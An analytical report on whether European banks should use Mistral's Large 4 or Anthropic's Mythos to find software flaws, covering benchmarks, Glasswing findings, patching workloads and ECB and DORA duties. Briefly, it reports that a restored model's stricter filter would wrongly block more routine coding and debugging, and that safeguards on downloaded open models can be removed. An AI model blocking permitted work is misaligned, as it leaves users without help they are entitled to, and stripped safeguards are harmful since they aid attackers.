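GLM-5.2 allows a rough indirect comparison between Large 4 and Anthropic's models. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6 on 70 short tasks, and about as well as the older Opus 4.5 in simulated attacks. Large 4 slightly outperformed GLM-5.2 on CTF Speedrun. This suggests that Large 4 is somewhere near Opus 4.6, and well behind Mythos Preview at long attacks. But the estimate depends on 19 tasks in a test that Mistral ran itself, and Large 4's best result, on CyberGym-E2E-AA, could mean that it is better at finding and fixing memory errors than the estimate suggests.

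Release dates alone can't establish whether Large 4 matches Mythos Preview. AISI found that the leading open-weight models trailed closed ones by four to seven months. At that pace, an open-weight model from October would match a closed one from between March and June, and Mythos Preview appeared in April. However, AISI said that its result did not predict whether open models would reproduce the recent jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. It had also chosen models likely to be the best in their class, which Large 4 is not on most of the tests above. Anthropic has since moved on to Mythos 5.2, so even a model equal to the April version would not match what vetted security teams can use now.

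### What a bank still needs to test

All three parts of the Cyber Index use open-source software. Models may have seen earlier versions of that code in training, along with its documentation and years of discussion about its bugs. A bank's own code, some of it very old, is unfamiliar to them. A bank could run its own version of Vercel's test on a copy of its code from before a round of repairs. Its maintenance records already list the repaired flaws, so it could count how many of them each model finds.

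False alarms may be the biggest problem. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, built a benchmark of 14,822 code samples in 16 programming languages to test whether models can tell real flaws from code that only looks dangerous. Some pairs of samples differ by one small change that makes the code safe. In other pairs the code is the same, but in one a protection elsewhere in the system blocks the attack. The negative bank transfer is a similar case, since the app's check makes the routine safe only if every payment has to pass through the app. AWS tested 12 models and found that they struggled with false alarms, according to Help Net Security's *AWS puts AI vulnerability detection to the test* (2026). The models had to answer in a single pass, without tools, so an agent that can run the code should do better.

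The problem would be worse in a bank than in that benchmark, where about half the samples are vulnerable. Suppose that 10,000 routines in a bank's code look risky but only 100 are vulnerable. A model that catches 90 of those and wrongly flags 10% of the safe routines would produce 90 correct reports and 990 false ones. Staff would waste time on eleven of every twelve reports, even though the model classified 90% of the routines correctly.

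AISI's simulations also lack live defences. Nobody is watching the network, and the model is not penalised for setting off an alarm, so the results cannot show whether Mythos could break into a well-defended bank. The testing lab Irregular has designed a benchmark called FrontierCyber that uses real phones, databases and online services with their normal protections in place and no planted bugs. To detect partial success, it hides markers that a model should not be able to see, such as an oddly named app on a phone whose browser the model is attacking. If the name appears in the model's reasoning, the model has probably got past the browser's limits. Help Net Security points out that scores are hard to compare over time because real systems keep changing, so Irregular ties each evaluation to a dated snapshot.

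Repairs are also hard to grade. In CyberBench, a patch passes if the program compiles, the original crash disappears and the program behaves like the developers' own repaired version on hidden inputs. Vals AI gives an example from libxml2, a widely used library for reading structured documents. One DeepSeek model's patch changed the code near the symptom and failed, while GPT-5.5 passed with a repair in another file. But a narrow patch can also pass if it blocks the crash the graders check for. In the payment example, a patch could reject negative amounts in the overnight files but leave the transfer routine unchanged. The test attack would then fail and ordinary payments would still work, but the flaw could be exploited if someone connected another system to the same routine.

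## What use by banks and security firms has shown

No bank has published results from using Mistral's models to search its software for flaws, before or after Bloomberg reported the talks in May 2026. Bloomberg's source for Mistral's earlier work with banking clients gave no count of flaws found, and neither BNP Paribas nor Mistral gave one at their press conference. Orange Cyberdefense has announced plans for the cyber variant, but no results.

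The closest evidence comes from organisations that used Mythos. It shows the work a large organisation faces after a strong model has gone through its code, and most of that work would be the same whoever supplied the model. A bank can't use this evidence to judge how good Large 4 is.

### What software makers found with Mythos

In roughly a month, about 50 partners found the 10,000 serious flaws that Anthropic announced in May. Anthropic reported that most partners had each found hundreds, and several said they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, including 400 of high or critical severity. Its team thought Mythos raised fewer false alarms than human testers do.

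Mozilla's results are the closest thing to a comparison between two models. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Opus 4.6. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas et al., 2026) reported that Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in two weeks. Mythos was probably better at finding flaws, but longer searches, more staff or better tools could explain some of the difference. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike told Reuters that his team had to build "a whole methodology" before it could use Mythos effectively.

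No partner reported a comparison group. A proper test would give two similar teams the same code for the same few weeks, with one team using Mythos and the other using a model that anyone can buy. The partners also chose what to tell Anthropic, and Anthropic chose what to publish. A company that found few flaws had no particular reason to announce it, while one that found many might have wanted to keep quiet until it had fixed them.

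The security writer Bruce Schneier was much more dismissive. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), he wrote that it was "just not true" that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws, and complained that Anthropic withheld the details. His first claim is hard to reconcile with Mozilla's results and XBOW's tests, but he is right that outsiders couldn't check the partners' totals.

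### How many reports were real, and how many led to a patch

There is better evidence for open-source software, which Anthropic searches itself. The company publishes running totals for Mythos and its other models. Openwall (2026), a security site, preserved some of the May figures, which makes it possible to compare them with those that Anthropic (2026) published in November:

| | 22 May | 2 November |
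|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

The first row includes every crash or suspected flaw that a model produced, before anyone checked it. By November, outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of these and judged 6,009 (94.2%) to be real.

This is an impressive result, but "real" here includes flaws that somebody else had already reported and flaws that the maintainers don't intend to fix, for instance because attackers can't normally reach the code. Maintainers can therefore have a much worse experience than the result suggests. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, had received 45 reports from Anthropic by early November, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet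 Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Of 34 reports in his tally, 19 were not vulnerabilities, six were low-severity vulnerabilities, and nine were awaiting a decision.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) links the curl reports to a new Anthropic service that leaves maintainers to check the findings themselves. A bank searching its own code would similarly have to check the findings itself, unless it paid an outside firm to filter them first.

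The models also overrate severity. Among findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude put 91.5% in the top two categories, while the maintainers put 51.3% there (Garrity, 2026, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*). Anthropic's own data show that, as of May, reviewers had checked 1,752 open-source findings that Mythos rated high or critical and confirmed that rating for 62.4%. Anthropic did not say who had rated the partners' 10,000 flaws, so that total might also shrink on review.

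Most of the findings are still waiting in a queue. Only 1,862 of the 6,009 confirmed flaws had gone to maintainers after an outside review. Anthropic sent another 3,225 findings directly, without that review, and wrote in October that it was "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings". Some maintainers had asked Anthropic in the spring to slow down.

Delay could give attackers time to find the same flaws. VulnCheck counted 1,654 duplicates among the 7,349 findings on Anthropic's public list, up from two in September. Some may be bugs that Anthropic's models found twice, but Garrity, who wrote both of VulnCheck's analyses, argues that the longer a finding waits, the more likely someone else is to find the same flaw.

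VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities, goes too far in calling the programme a failure. It says that only 217 flaws have been fixed, but it counts only entries marked as fixed on the public list, and Anthropic's total is 629. VulnCheck also notes that attackers are known to have used only two of the 442 Anthropic findings listed in the public catalogue of known flaws. This may mean that most of the flaws were not very useful to attackers, but it could also mean that defenders found them first.

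Anthropic reported in May that serious open-source bugs took two weeks to patch on average. That average leaves out the slowest repairs, because it includes only finished ones and maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious bugs reported to them.

Companies can patch vulnerabilities faster when they are fixing their own code. In Claude Security's first three weeks, customers used it to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. At the time, it ran on Opus 4.7, which was generally available, rather than on Mythos.

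### What American banks reported

Banks have published far less about their findings than software makers have, and most of what is known comes from unnamed people quoted in Reuters' *Anthropic's Mythos sends US banks rushing to plug cyber holes* (2026). One of them said Mythos was finding several hundred to thousands of low- to moderate-severity flaws. Banks were patching some of these in days, when they might previously have taken weeks, and might have to take systems offline more often to keep up.

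Several sources said that Mythos was very good at combining low-severity flaws into a serious one. Banks that have always left such flaws until last may need to reassess them together.

The large American banks passed some of what they learned to smaller banks without access. One also gave a presentation to euro-area lenders at a European Central Bank (ECB) meeting on 26 May, according to CNA's *ECB tells banks to invest more to get a grip on AI*. The presentation could have taught European banks how to organise the work and which kinds of flaw to expect, though not what was wrong with their own code.

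Bank of America has given the clearest account of how much work patching takes. Its chief executive, Brian Moynihan, said in October that the bank had hired 1,000 contractors in the second quarter to help the 3,000 people already working on it. The contractors were still there, according to IBTimes Australia's *Bank of America Hired 1,000 Contractors to Patch Software Flaws*. The bank was patching its suppliers' software as well as its own.

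Moynihan also mentioned a cost of a "couple hundred million plus" dollars for the third quarter. This covered both patching and work on the bank's controls against money laundering, and he did not split the sum, though some commentators have treated it as the cost of patching alone. The bank did not disclose how many flaws it had found or fixed, according to Global Security Mag's *Bank of America hired 1,000 contractors to patch software vulnerabilities*. The hiring is good evidence that the bank took the problem seriously, but without those counts outsiders cannot tell how much safer it became.

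Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag that the hiring created a new risk. A list of a bank's unpatched flaws shows an attacker where to strike, and 1,000 outsiders might now be able to see parts of it.

Anthropic has reported one success at a partner bank, where Mythos helped stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer. A criminal had broken into a customer's email account and made fake phone calls. This was useful fraud detection, but it adds no evidence about finding flaws in software.

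### From a report to a repair

The invented flaw that let a negative payment move money backwards shows why repairs take so many people. Suppose a supplier wrote the program that reads the overnight payment files, and the bank wrote the transfer routine. A security analyst receives the AI agent's report, runs the same file through a test copy of the system and sees the money move the wrong way. She rates the flaw moderate because only corporate customers can send these files. A week later, another report describes a weakness in the customers' login page. Together the two flaws would let a stranger send a file, so she raises the rating to high.

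Next she has to find out who is responsible for the problem and may change the routine. This takes several days because the team that wrote it has been reorganised twice. That team can make the routine reject negative amounts, but the supplier's program should reject them too, so the bank contacts the supplier and waits for a patch. Meanwhile a tester discovers that another department uses negative amounts to reverse mistaken payments. Rejecting all negative amounts would have blocked these legitimate reversals, so the programmers have to write a different fix. They test it with a full night's payments, and the bank installs it at the weekend, when few customers will notice an interruption.

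The AI agent might have needed an hour for its part. When the supplier's patch arrives, banks also need to install it quickly. The ECB's Frank Elderson warned in The Irish Times' *ECB summons banks to urge them to fix flaws* (2026) that attackers may be able to work out a flaw from its patch in as little as 30 minutes.

Now suppose the bank receives 1,000 reports at once. Half are real, and its teams can fix 50 flaws a week, so they need ten weeks to fix them all. The table shows how different improvements would change this. All the numbers are invented, and staff are assumed to check reports fast enough to keep the repair teams busy.

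| | Real flaws | Fixes per week | Weeks needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 500 | 50 | 10 |
| The model raises no false alarms | 500 | 50 | 10 |
| The model finds twice as many real flaws | 1,000 | 50 | 20 |
| The model drafts patches, so teams finish more | 500 | 75 | About 7 |

If each report takes half an hour to check, a model that raises no false alarms saves the analysts 250 hours. But the repairs still take ten weeks unless those analysts can help with them. A model that finds more flaws makes the repair queue longer. The bank is still better off knowing about the flaws, since they were there anyway, but it gets the full benefit only as it repairs them.

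Better ranking could help more than either. Suppose 50 of the 500 flaws are dangerous. If the bank fixes flaws in random order, some of the dangerous ones will probably wait until the ninth or tenth week, but if the model picks them out correctly, the bank can fix them all in the first. A working exploit helps with ranking, but the models tend to overrate severity, which makes it harder. If nine in ten flaws are rated "high", the rating doesn't help the bank decide which to fix first.

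Models can also help with repairs. Anthropic wrote in June that many partners were using Mythos to draft patches and to check new code before release. These checks reduce the number of new flaws that need fixing later. A better model will not do much to speed up finding the person responsible for a fix, waiting for a supplier or choosing a safe weekend to install the patch.

Marc Camus of BNP Paribas was describing this queue when he said that many flaws now arrive at once. Banks without access to Mythos face it too, because they have to install patches for flaws that other companies discover. Palo Alto Networks put more than five times the usual number of patches into one release in the spring. Microsoft said its releases would keep growing for some time.

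People disagree about how long this will last. Moynihan expects Bank of America's costs to fall, because "once you patch, you don't have to patch as much". John Strand, who owns Black Hills Information Security, told Global Security Mag that the work never ends because software keeps changing and new flaws keep appearing. Moynihan is probably right about the backlog in old code, which is finite. But the queue will still grow if better models and new software add flaws to it faster than teams fix them.

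Bank of America could hire enough people to handle the first rush, but most banks can't. In IT Brew's *Anthropic’s Glasswing spreads its wings*, Jessica Ji of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology called it a "huge, open question" how much organisations with fewer resources would benefit. An inexpensive model from Mistral would remove one obstacle for a small European bank, but the bank would still be short of people to act on the model's findings.

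### Attacks on financial firms in autumn 2026

Attackers had started to use AI to find flaws before the autumn. In May, according to PYMNTS, Google reported what it believed was the first known zero-day exploit developed with AI, part of a planned mass attack. By November, financial regulators around the world had stepped up their warnings about cyberattacks, citing AI's growth in particular. The link between AI and the large thefts that financial firms suffered that autumn is less clear.

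The most serious confirmed case at a European bank was at Crédit Mutuel Arkéa, a French group with more than 5.8 million customers. In early November it said about €100 million was missing. The attackers used one of the bank's own accounts to send money to other banks, according to CNA's *French bank Credit Mutuel Arkea says €100 million missing after cyberattack*. They used the platform of an outside service provider, which the bank declined to name. Customers lost no money, though some of their transfers were delayed.

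The bank said the thieves had converted the money into cryptocurrency and that it had blocked some of the money, according to The Jakarta Post's *French bank says cyberattack stole around $100 million* (2026). The missing sum equals more than 40% of the group's profit for the first half of the year. Some outlets reported a loss of $133 million, but the bank said the true figure was lower and that it was too early to give a final one, according to Cybernews' *French bank Credit Mutuel Arkea hit by major cyberattack*.

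A week earlier, thieves had taken $6.3 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Binance. The FBI attributed the theft to North Korean hackers, according to a headline in UNN's *Hackers withdrew about €100 million* (2026). None of these reports says the attackers in either case used AI.

Paris prosecutors opened an investigation into the attack. Arkéa ruled out human error and called the attack sophisticated but did not explain the method, so it is impossible to say whether a model like Mythos or Large 4 would have helped. If the attackers used a flaw in the provider's platform, the provider would have been better placed than the bank to find it. If they got in with stolen login details, searching the code would probably not have stopped them.

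## What European bank supervisors have found and require

The thieves at Arkéa used an outside provider's platform. Banks' dependence on such providers also worries the ECB, which directly supervises the euro area's largest banks. In 2026 the ECB told these banks to prepare for AI-driven attacks, but it did not tell them to get an AI model that finds flaws, and it left the choice of supplier to them.

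### What the ECB asked for in May and July

On 13 May, the day Bloomberg reported Mistral's talks, the ECB published comments by Frank Elderson, vice-chair of its supervisory board. Elderson said that euro-area banks' lack of access to Mythos made the problem more serious but was no excuse for doing nothing, according to Dünya's *Avrupa Merkez Bankası yapay zeka kaynaklı siber saldırı riskine karşı bankaları uyardı*. He wanted banks and their technology contractors to fix even small flaws quickly, without waiting for the next long update cycle. His advice is consistent with American banks' finding that Mythos combined minor flaws into serious ones.

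CPO Magazine reported that Luis de Guindos, then the ECB's vice-president, thought banks were unprepared partly because they did not know what the new models could do.

The formal request came on 7 July, when the supervisory board's chair, Claudia Buch (2026), in *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats*, wrote to the chief executives of the banks under direct ECB supervision. She gave them until 31 October to submit an action plan with resources, responsibilities and dates. In the short term, they were to concentrate on:

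- finding and patching flaws faster and in larger numbers
- improving monitoring, detection and "AI-enabled defensive capabilities"
- checking that they manage the risks from outside suppliers well enough

The first priority was systems exposed to the internet, including any third-party and open-source software in them. Longer-term work included replacing outdated technology and practising recovery from an attack.

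Buch named no AI model or supplier and called the change a long-term shift rather than "a risk tied to any single tool". Linklaters' *ECB tells EU banks to submit AI defence plans* (2026) described the short-term work as a response to "Mythos-class" models, but that is the law firm's phrase.

She said banks could add AI tools to their vulnerability scanning "where appropriate", after thoroughly assessing the benefits and risks, and with safeguards and human oversight. A bank could therefore meet the letter's requirements without Mythos or Large 4 if it had another credible way to find and fix flaws quickly. A bank that chose either model would need evidence that the model helped, and Large 4's uneven test results would matter more than Mistral's nationality.

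The ECB also postponed an annual IT questionnaire from September 2026 to February 2027 to free up some time for the extra work. It offered to consider adjusting inspections case by case.

The October deadline applied only to the plans. Buch's letter does not contain the end-of-2026 deadline for demonstrating readiness that The Next Web's *ECB tells eurozone banks to tighten cyber-security* reported in May. Each bank sets its own timetable, and a team of supervisors monitors its progress. Portfolio's *Az EKB szerint az AI felgyorsítja a kibertámadásokat* (2026) notes that the passing of the deadline doesn't prove that every bank submitted a complete plan, let alone carried it out.

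A&O Shearman's *ECB requires significant institutions to address AI-enabled cybersecurity threats* (2026) called the ECB's letter a "material escalation" of what supervisors expect. But on 1 December Buch told European lawmakers that the requirements had not really changed, although attacks had become faster and more severe, according to a Reuters report carried by Asharq Al-Awsat. Both descriptions are reasonable, because the letter is based on duties banks already had under DORA, the EU's technology-risk rules, but a bank that used to take a month to apply an urgent patch may now have to justify the delay. Buch added that the ECB would share good practice once it had reviewed the banks' plans.

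### What the ECB measured in November

The ECB published a more detailed analysis, *Decoding the cyber-AI nexus* (Gardó, Klaus and colleagues, 2026), on 16 November as part of its *Financial Stability Review* (2026). It examines how AI changes attacks, banks' defences and the chance that an attack on one firm disrupts many. The analysis combines a database of cyberattacks, AI benchmark scores, comparisons of models and their costs, and the reports of major incidents that banks must file under DORA.

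The incident reports are the most direct evidence about banks. According to CNA's *Outsourcing is a bigger risk than scams for euro zone banks* (2026), around a fifth of major incidents at euro-area banks between the start of 2025 and September 2026 began with outside providers. Malicious acts caused a relatively small share, and most of those incidents had little impact. Better flaw-finding would probably have prevented only a minority of the incidents in that period. It could also cause a few if banks rushed faulty patches into working systems.

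These figures count incidents rather than losses, so a small share of incidents does not mean a small risk. One malicious theft can cost more than many brief outages. The figures also end before the Arkéa theft, which was both malicious and connected to a provider.

The attack database, the European Repository of Cyber Incidents, is less informative about banks. It records publicly reported attacks that have a political dimension or involve critical infrastructure. EconoTimes' *ECB says AI could give cyberattackers an advantage over banks* (2026) reports that the database leaves out many ransomware attacks carried out for money. Its managers broadened its inclusion rules in February 2023, which may partly explain the later rise in recorded attacks. The rise is therefore poor evidence that AI has increased attacks on banks. Gardó and colleagues acknowledge these limits.

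They also used benchmarks to see how quickly other developers caught up with Mythos. Chinese models matched Mythos on simpler cybersecurity tests four months after its April release, but only the most advanced models could handle the harder tests. European models improved more slowly than American and Chinese ones. This comparison covers groups of models, so it does not show how good Large 4 is, but it should make a bank wary of assuming that a European substitute will keep up.

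The ECB's latest annual review found cyber and IT deficiencies at 92% of lenders and gave nearly three-quarters poor scores (Walker, 2026, *ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks*). A deficiency may be minor, so the scores are more worrying than the 92%. Portfolio reports that in November the ECB nevertheless judged euro-area banks' defences to be good and found that no cyber event had so far endangered the banking system as a whole. Both findings can be true because banks can be better prepared than other industries and still fall short of what their supervisors want.

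### Why the ECB thinks attackers may gain

Gardó and colleagues' central judgement from these facts is that AI could favour attackers, at least in the near term. They argue that AI agents reduce the expertise needed for a complex attack, so attackers become limited more by money than by skill, and cheap models make that money go further. Users can also download and modify many Chinese models and, according to Kurir's *Veštačka inteligencija ubrzava sajber napade*, remove their built-in safeguards.

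Defenders can use the same models as attackers, but they face more expense and have more to check. The best models are expensive and can slow a bank's systems. If an outside company runs the model, the bank may have to share sensitive information about its defences. Staff need time to test and install each patch, and attackers can exploit the flaw in the meantime. Banks also take longer than attackers to make decisions, partly because of regulation.

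The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, made a similar argument in July. It estimated that launching an attack with AI costs between $50 and $10,000, depending on the model, according to ABA Banking Journal (2026). The lower figure may leave out failed attempts, which accounted for most of the cost of Anthropic's OpenBSD search. The BIS also argued that a bank has to protect every way in because an attacker needs only one, which is true whatever an attack costs.

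Attackers' advantage may not last, since banks can search their own code before attackers see it. The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), the EU body that monitors risks to the whole financial system, also limited its forecast, writing that undiscovered flaws "may give threat actors an advantage in the short to medium term" (ESRB, 2026). How long the advantage lasts depends largely on how fast organisations patch, which neither institution can predict from benchmark scores.

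Gardó and colleagues note that large technology providers "often have privileged access" to the strongest models and know how to use them. A bank without access to Mythos may therefore be safer outsourcing to such a provider than running everything itself. But these providers tend to be based outside the EU, and many banks use the same few, so a failure at one could stop services at many banks at once.

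They illustrate how such failures spread with the October 2025 outage at Amazon's cloud business. A fault in an automated system in Virginia cut customers off from a database service and spread to other services, and users in more than 60 countries reported problems. Financial services made up only a small part of those reports, and no attack was involved. Dependence on a shared supplier can therefore be dangerous even without an attacker, and a European supplier could create the same danger if enough banks relied on it.

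### DORA duties for a bank with an AI flaw finder

DORA has no procedure for supervisors to approve an AI model for finding flaws. A bank decides for itself whether to use one, and its supervisors can later ask how it decided. The duties below apply to banks in the EU. British and Swiss banks answer to their own regulators at home.

Under Article 5(2), a bank's management body is ultimately responsible for managing its technology risk. Article 28(1) keeps the bank fully responsible when it hires an outside supplier. If Mythos misses a flaw or Large 4 writes a faulty patch, the bank cannot pass its legal duties on to the developer. Buch wrote in July that banks remain "fully accountable" for risks from outsourced services.

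Article 9(4) requires banks to record, test and approve changes to their systems in a controlled way, and to have a patching policy. Articles 24 and 25 require a testing programme that can include vulnerability scans, source code reviews and penetration tests. An AI model can help with all of these, but a person still has to decide which findings are real and which fixes are safe.

Stricter rules apply if the model supports what Article 3 calls a "critical or important function", meaning one whose failure would seriously harm the bank's finances, services or compliance with the law. A bank that uses a model to search its payment code four times a year could lose the model for a month without interrupting payments, so it could reasonably decide that the model does not support such a function. If the bank instead required the model to check every emergency patch before it entered the payment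 system, losing the model could delay urgent repairs, and the stricter rules would probably apply.

Article 30(2) of the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires every contract for technology services to state, among other things, where the supplier processes and stores data, how it protects that data, and how the bank can end the contract. For critical functions, Article 30(3) adds rights to inspect and audit the supplier, help with security tests, and a transition period when the contract ends. A supplier that refuses these terms is unsuitable for a critical function, wherever it is based.

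Article 28(3) of DORA requires a bank to keep a register of all its contracts for technology services and to provide it to supervisors on request. The bank must also tell its supervisor in good time about planned contracts that support critical functions. This duty to inform is the closest DORA comes to requiring prior approval.

Article 28(8) requires banks to have a tested exit plan for critical functions, so that they can leave a supplier without disrupting their work. The American order that cut off Mythos 5 in June is a realistic case for them to plan for.

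Article 26 requires the banks that authorities select to undergo a threat-led penetration test at least every three years. The test simulates an attack on a bank's live systems, based on how real attackers behave. Banks under direct ECB supervision must use external testers. Article 27 requires testers to have suitable expertise, independent assurance about how they manage risks, and insurance. A bank cannot meet the testing requirement by running Large 4 on its own code. Orange Cyberdefense could use Mistral's cyber variant in such a test if the company met the conditions for testers, but it would have to keep the model from damaging live systems.

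### Applying DORA to the three cases

A bank choosing between an American closed model, Mistral's hosted service and its own copy of Large 4 would face these duties:

| DORA duty | Mythos through Anthropic | Large 4 on Mistral's service | Large 4 on the bank's machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility for technology risk (Articles 5 and 28(1)) | The bank's | The bank's | The bank's |
| Contract terms (Article 30) | Apply | Apply | Apply to any paid support |
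| Register (Article 28(3)) | Entry needed | Entry needed | Probably no entry for a free download without support |
| Exit plan, for critical functions (Article 28(8)) | Needed | Needed | Needed for any critical support, but the bank keeps the model |
| Assessment of foreign law, for critical functions (Article 29(2)) | Needed for the American company | Needed for any subcontractor outside the EU | Usually not needed |
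| Threat-led tests (Articles 26 and 27) | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |

Only the assessment of foreign law depends directly on the supplier's nationality. Under Article 29(2), if a supplier outside the EU supports a critical function, the bank must consider whether the supplier complies with EU data protection rules and how effectively the law is enforced in its home country. The test depends on where the contracting company is established, so an American developer could fall outside it by signing through an Irish subsidiary. The bank would still have to weigh the risk from the American parent if the parent ran the model as a subcontractor.

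Under Article 31(12) of DORA, if EU authorities designate a non-EU supplier as critical to the financial sector, banks may use it only if it sets up an EU subsidiary within a year. The regulation therefore allows banks to use American suppliers.

Even Mistral's hosted service may send some data to subcontractors outside the EU, so a bank that wants a purely European service has to specify that in the contract. A bank also needs an exit plan if the service supports a critical function, because Mistral retires old models and could fail or be sold.

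Where the model is hosted matters more than the supplier's nationality. If the bank uses a hosted model from either company, parts of its code and a list of the code's flaws leave the bank's own systems. The bank has to check where they go, how long the supplier keeps them and who can read them. It would need to review Anthropic's standard 30-day retention and Mistral's terms.

If a bank runs Large 4 on its own computers, most of these questions go away, but the bank takes on other work. It has to list the system among its technology assets under Article 8 and protect it under Article 9. It also has to control who can use a model that comes without Mistral's filters, keep the surrounding software up to date, and secure the stored list of flaws. If the computers are in another company's data centre, the hosting is an outside service that needs a contract and a register entry.

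It is less clear whether the download counts as a technology service. Article 3 defines these services as ones provided "on an ongoing basis", which a single free download probably is not. But the EU's standard forms for the register include a category for software licences, so a bank in doubt should ask its supervisor.

### Whether a European model is easier to approve

A European hosted service can be somewhat easier for a bank to approve for a critical function. If the supplier and its subcontractors are all in the EU, the bank doesn't have to assess foreign law or justify data transfers, and an order like the American one in June is less likely to cut off its access. For other functions, the legal difference is smaller.

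A bank must still complete the rest of the assessment. Article 28(4) requires it to investigate any supplier before signing and to identify conflicts of interest. Mistral could be harder to assess than its American competitors on some of these points because it is much smaller. BNP Paribas and Belfius would also have to consider that they own shares in Mistral. Article 28(5) requires suppliers to meet appropriate information security standards, and being based in Paris is not evidence that Mistral does.

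Banks can also get the biggest simplification, running the model in-house, with non-European models. DORA's requirements for a downloaded Chinese or American model would be much the same as for Large 4. A bank might still reject a Chinese model for political or security reasons, but that would be its own judgement about risk.

Supervisors have expressed some sympathy for European suppliers in policy statements. In July the ESRB warned that the concentration of leading AI developers outside the EU created "strategic dependency", and called for more European "strategic autonomy". In November the ECB criticised banks' reliance on a limited number of American suppliers of critical IT services, according to Boursorama's *La BCE appelle à renforcer la coopération* (2026). These statements give governments and banks a reason to want more European suppliers, but they include no promise that a bank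 will face fewer questions if it chooses one.

Buch's letter sets the same conditions for AI tools from every supplier, European or not. In Germany, BaFin's new division for IT inspections has to apply the same DORA articles whether a bank uses a French or an American model. A bank that chose Large 4 would have to show its inspectors what the model found, who checked the findings and how quickly the bank made repairs.

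## The arguments for a European model and for open weights

Mistral's case for Large 4 is that Europe needs its own AI model for finding software flaws, and that open weights serve defenders best, whoever trained the model. A bank could accept only the first claim and use a closed model from a Paris company, or accept only the second and download an open-weight Chinese model.

### Whether Europe needs its own model

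A model that looks for flaws has to read a bank's source code, and it produces a list of weaknesses that would be useful to an attacker. Mistral said in October that banks and other customers could use Large 4 "without exposing their most valuable knowledge to anyone outside their own walls", according to The Straits Times' *France’s Mistral unveils ‘Le Chonk’, its latest model in sovereign AI push*. Mensch had made a similar point about military code in May.

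This argument assumes that a foreign supplier, or a government with power over it, might read a bank's code or pass it on, which the bank can't rule out. The bank can prevent this by running the model on its own disconnected server, which sends nothing to the developer, wherever the developer is based. If the bank uses Mistral's hosted service, it still has to trust an outside company, although one that European courts can reach. Secrecy is therefore a better reason to control where the model runs than to have Europeans train it.

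A real event supports the argument from continuity of access. After the American order of 12 June, Anthropic's customers lost Fable 5 for 19 days. *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5 access* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that the model came back with a stricter filter, which the company warned would wrongly block more routine coding and debugging. In October, Mistral argued that companies and governments should not depend on a closed supplier that could arbitrarily disable their cyber defences, according to Alliancy's *Avec Mistral Large 4, Mistral AI mise sur l'open weight*.

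The June order did not affect Anthropic's other models, so a bank could have kept searching its code with Opus. But the order shows that a government can remove a leading model overnight without explaining why. Any downloaded model, including a Chinese one, protects a bank against this.

A European developer matters more for future models than for current ones. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) says that in July the US government signalled it might sanction Chinese AI companies, and that Beijing was reportedly considering export limits on open-weight models. If either happened, banks would keep the Chinese models they had already downloaded but might not get newer ones. Since attackers' tools improve every few months, a bank would not want to rely on a 2026 model in 2028.

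The third argument is that having an alternative gives customers bargaining power, so a supplier or its government can demand less of them. Mensch told WIRED that people increasingly understand AI as "a major vector of power". Nicolas Granatino, an investor with a stake in Mistral, told the magazine that everyone outside the United States and China should take part in open-source AI "because it takes leverage away".

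The history of Mythos gives this argument little support so far. OpenAI offered its security model to EU bodies in May, but ENISA still waited until September for Mythos 5 and did not get version 5.1. OpenAI is also American, though, and could not have protected Europe from an American order. A European model might provide more leverage, but only if Anthropic and Washington believed Europeans would be content to use it.

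### American chips, foreign money and Chinese models

Mistral's independence is limited because it trained Large 4 on American processors, and the American government could restrict sales of new ones. Mistral could keep using the processors it already has, so the effect would be slower than switching off a hosted model, but a restriction could hold back its next models. Mistral's Guillaume Lample told Journal du Net in October that a lack of computing power had made it hard to release models more often. He said the capacity bought in the company's previous funding round, which had closed more than a year earlier, was only about to arrive.

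Foreign ownership is probably a smaller problem. According to The Decoder's *Mistral CEO Arthur Mensch warns France*, Mensch told the parliamentary inquiry in May that American investors held less than 30% of Mistral, and that the company would have preferred European money but could not raise enough. He said Mistral planned to stay independent and eventually list its shares. The American stake may have changed since Samsung led a funding round in September. Shareholders cannot recall weights that a bank has downloaded, but they could influence whether Mistral is sold or keeps publishing its models.

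The company may also need more of their money. Alliancy reports that OpenAI raised $122 billion early in 2026. That is about 36 times what Mistral raised in September.

A gap in ability would be more serious for a bank, because the flaws a model misses stay unfixed. Mistral says the released version of Large 4 scores 51% on the Cyber Index, according to *Mistral открыла веса ИИ-модели с триллионом параметров*. That is one point above the preview and five points below the October score of Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro. Mistral nevertheless called the new version the world's best open-weight model for cybersecurity, according to The Geek's *Mistral выпустила Le Chonk с триллионом параметров и открытыми весами*.

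Large 4 does worse in broader tests. Libero's *Il nuovo asso dell'intelligenza artificiale europea?* reports that it came 32nd of 44 models on Vals AI's general index. A bank could still use Large 4 for code that must stay on its premises and send less sensitive code to a stronger model.

The most awkward evidence against the claim that Europe needs a European model is that Mistral itself offers a Chinese one. According to Cybernews, Mistral began offering other companies' models in August, starting with GLM-5.3 from Z.ai in Beijing. Mistral's changelog lists GLM-5.3 as generally available only from 28 September, but shows that the platform carried the older GLM-5.2 before then. Customers may have had limited access to GLM-5.3 in August, or Cybernews may have confused the two versions.

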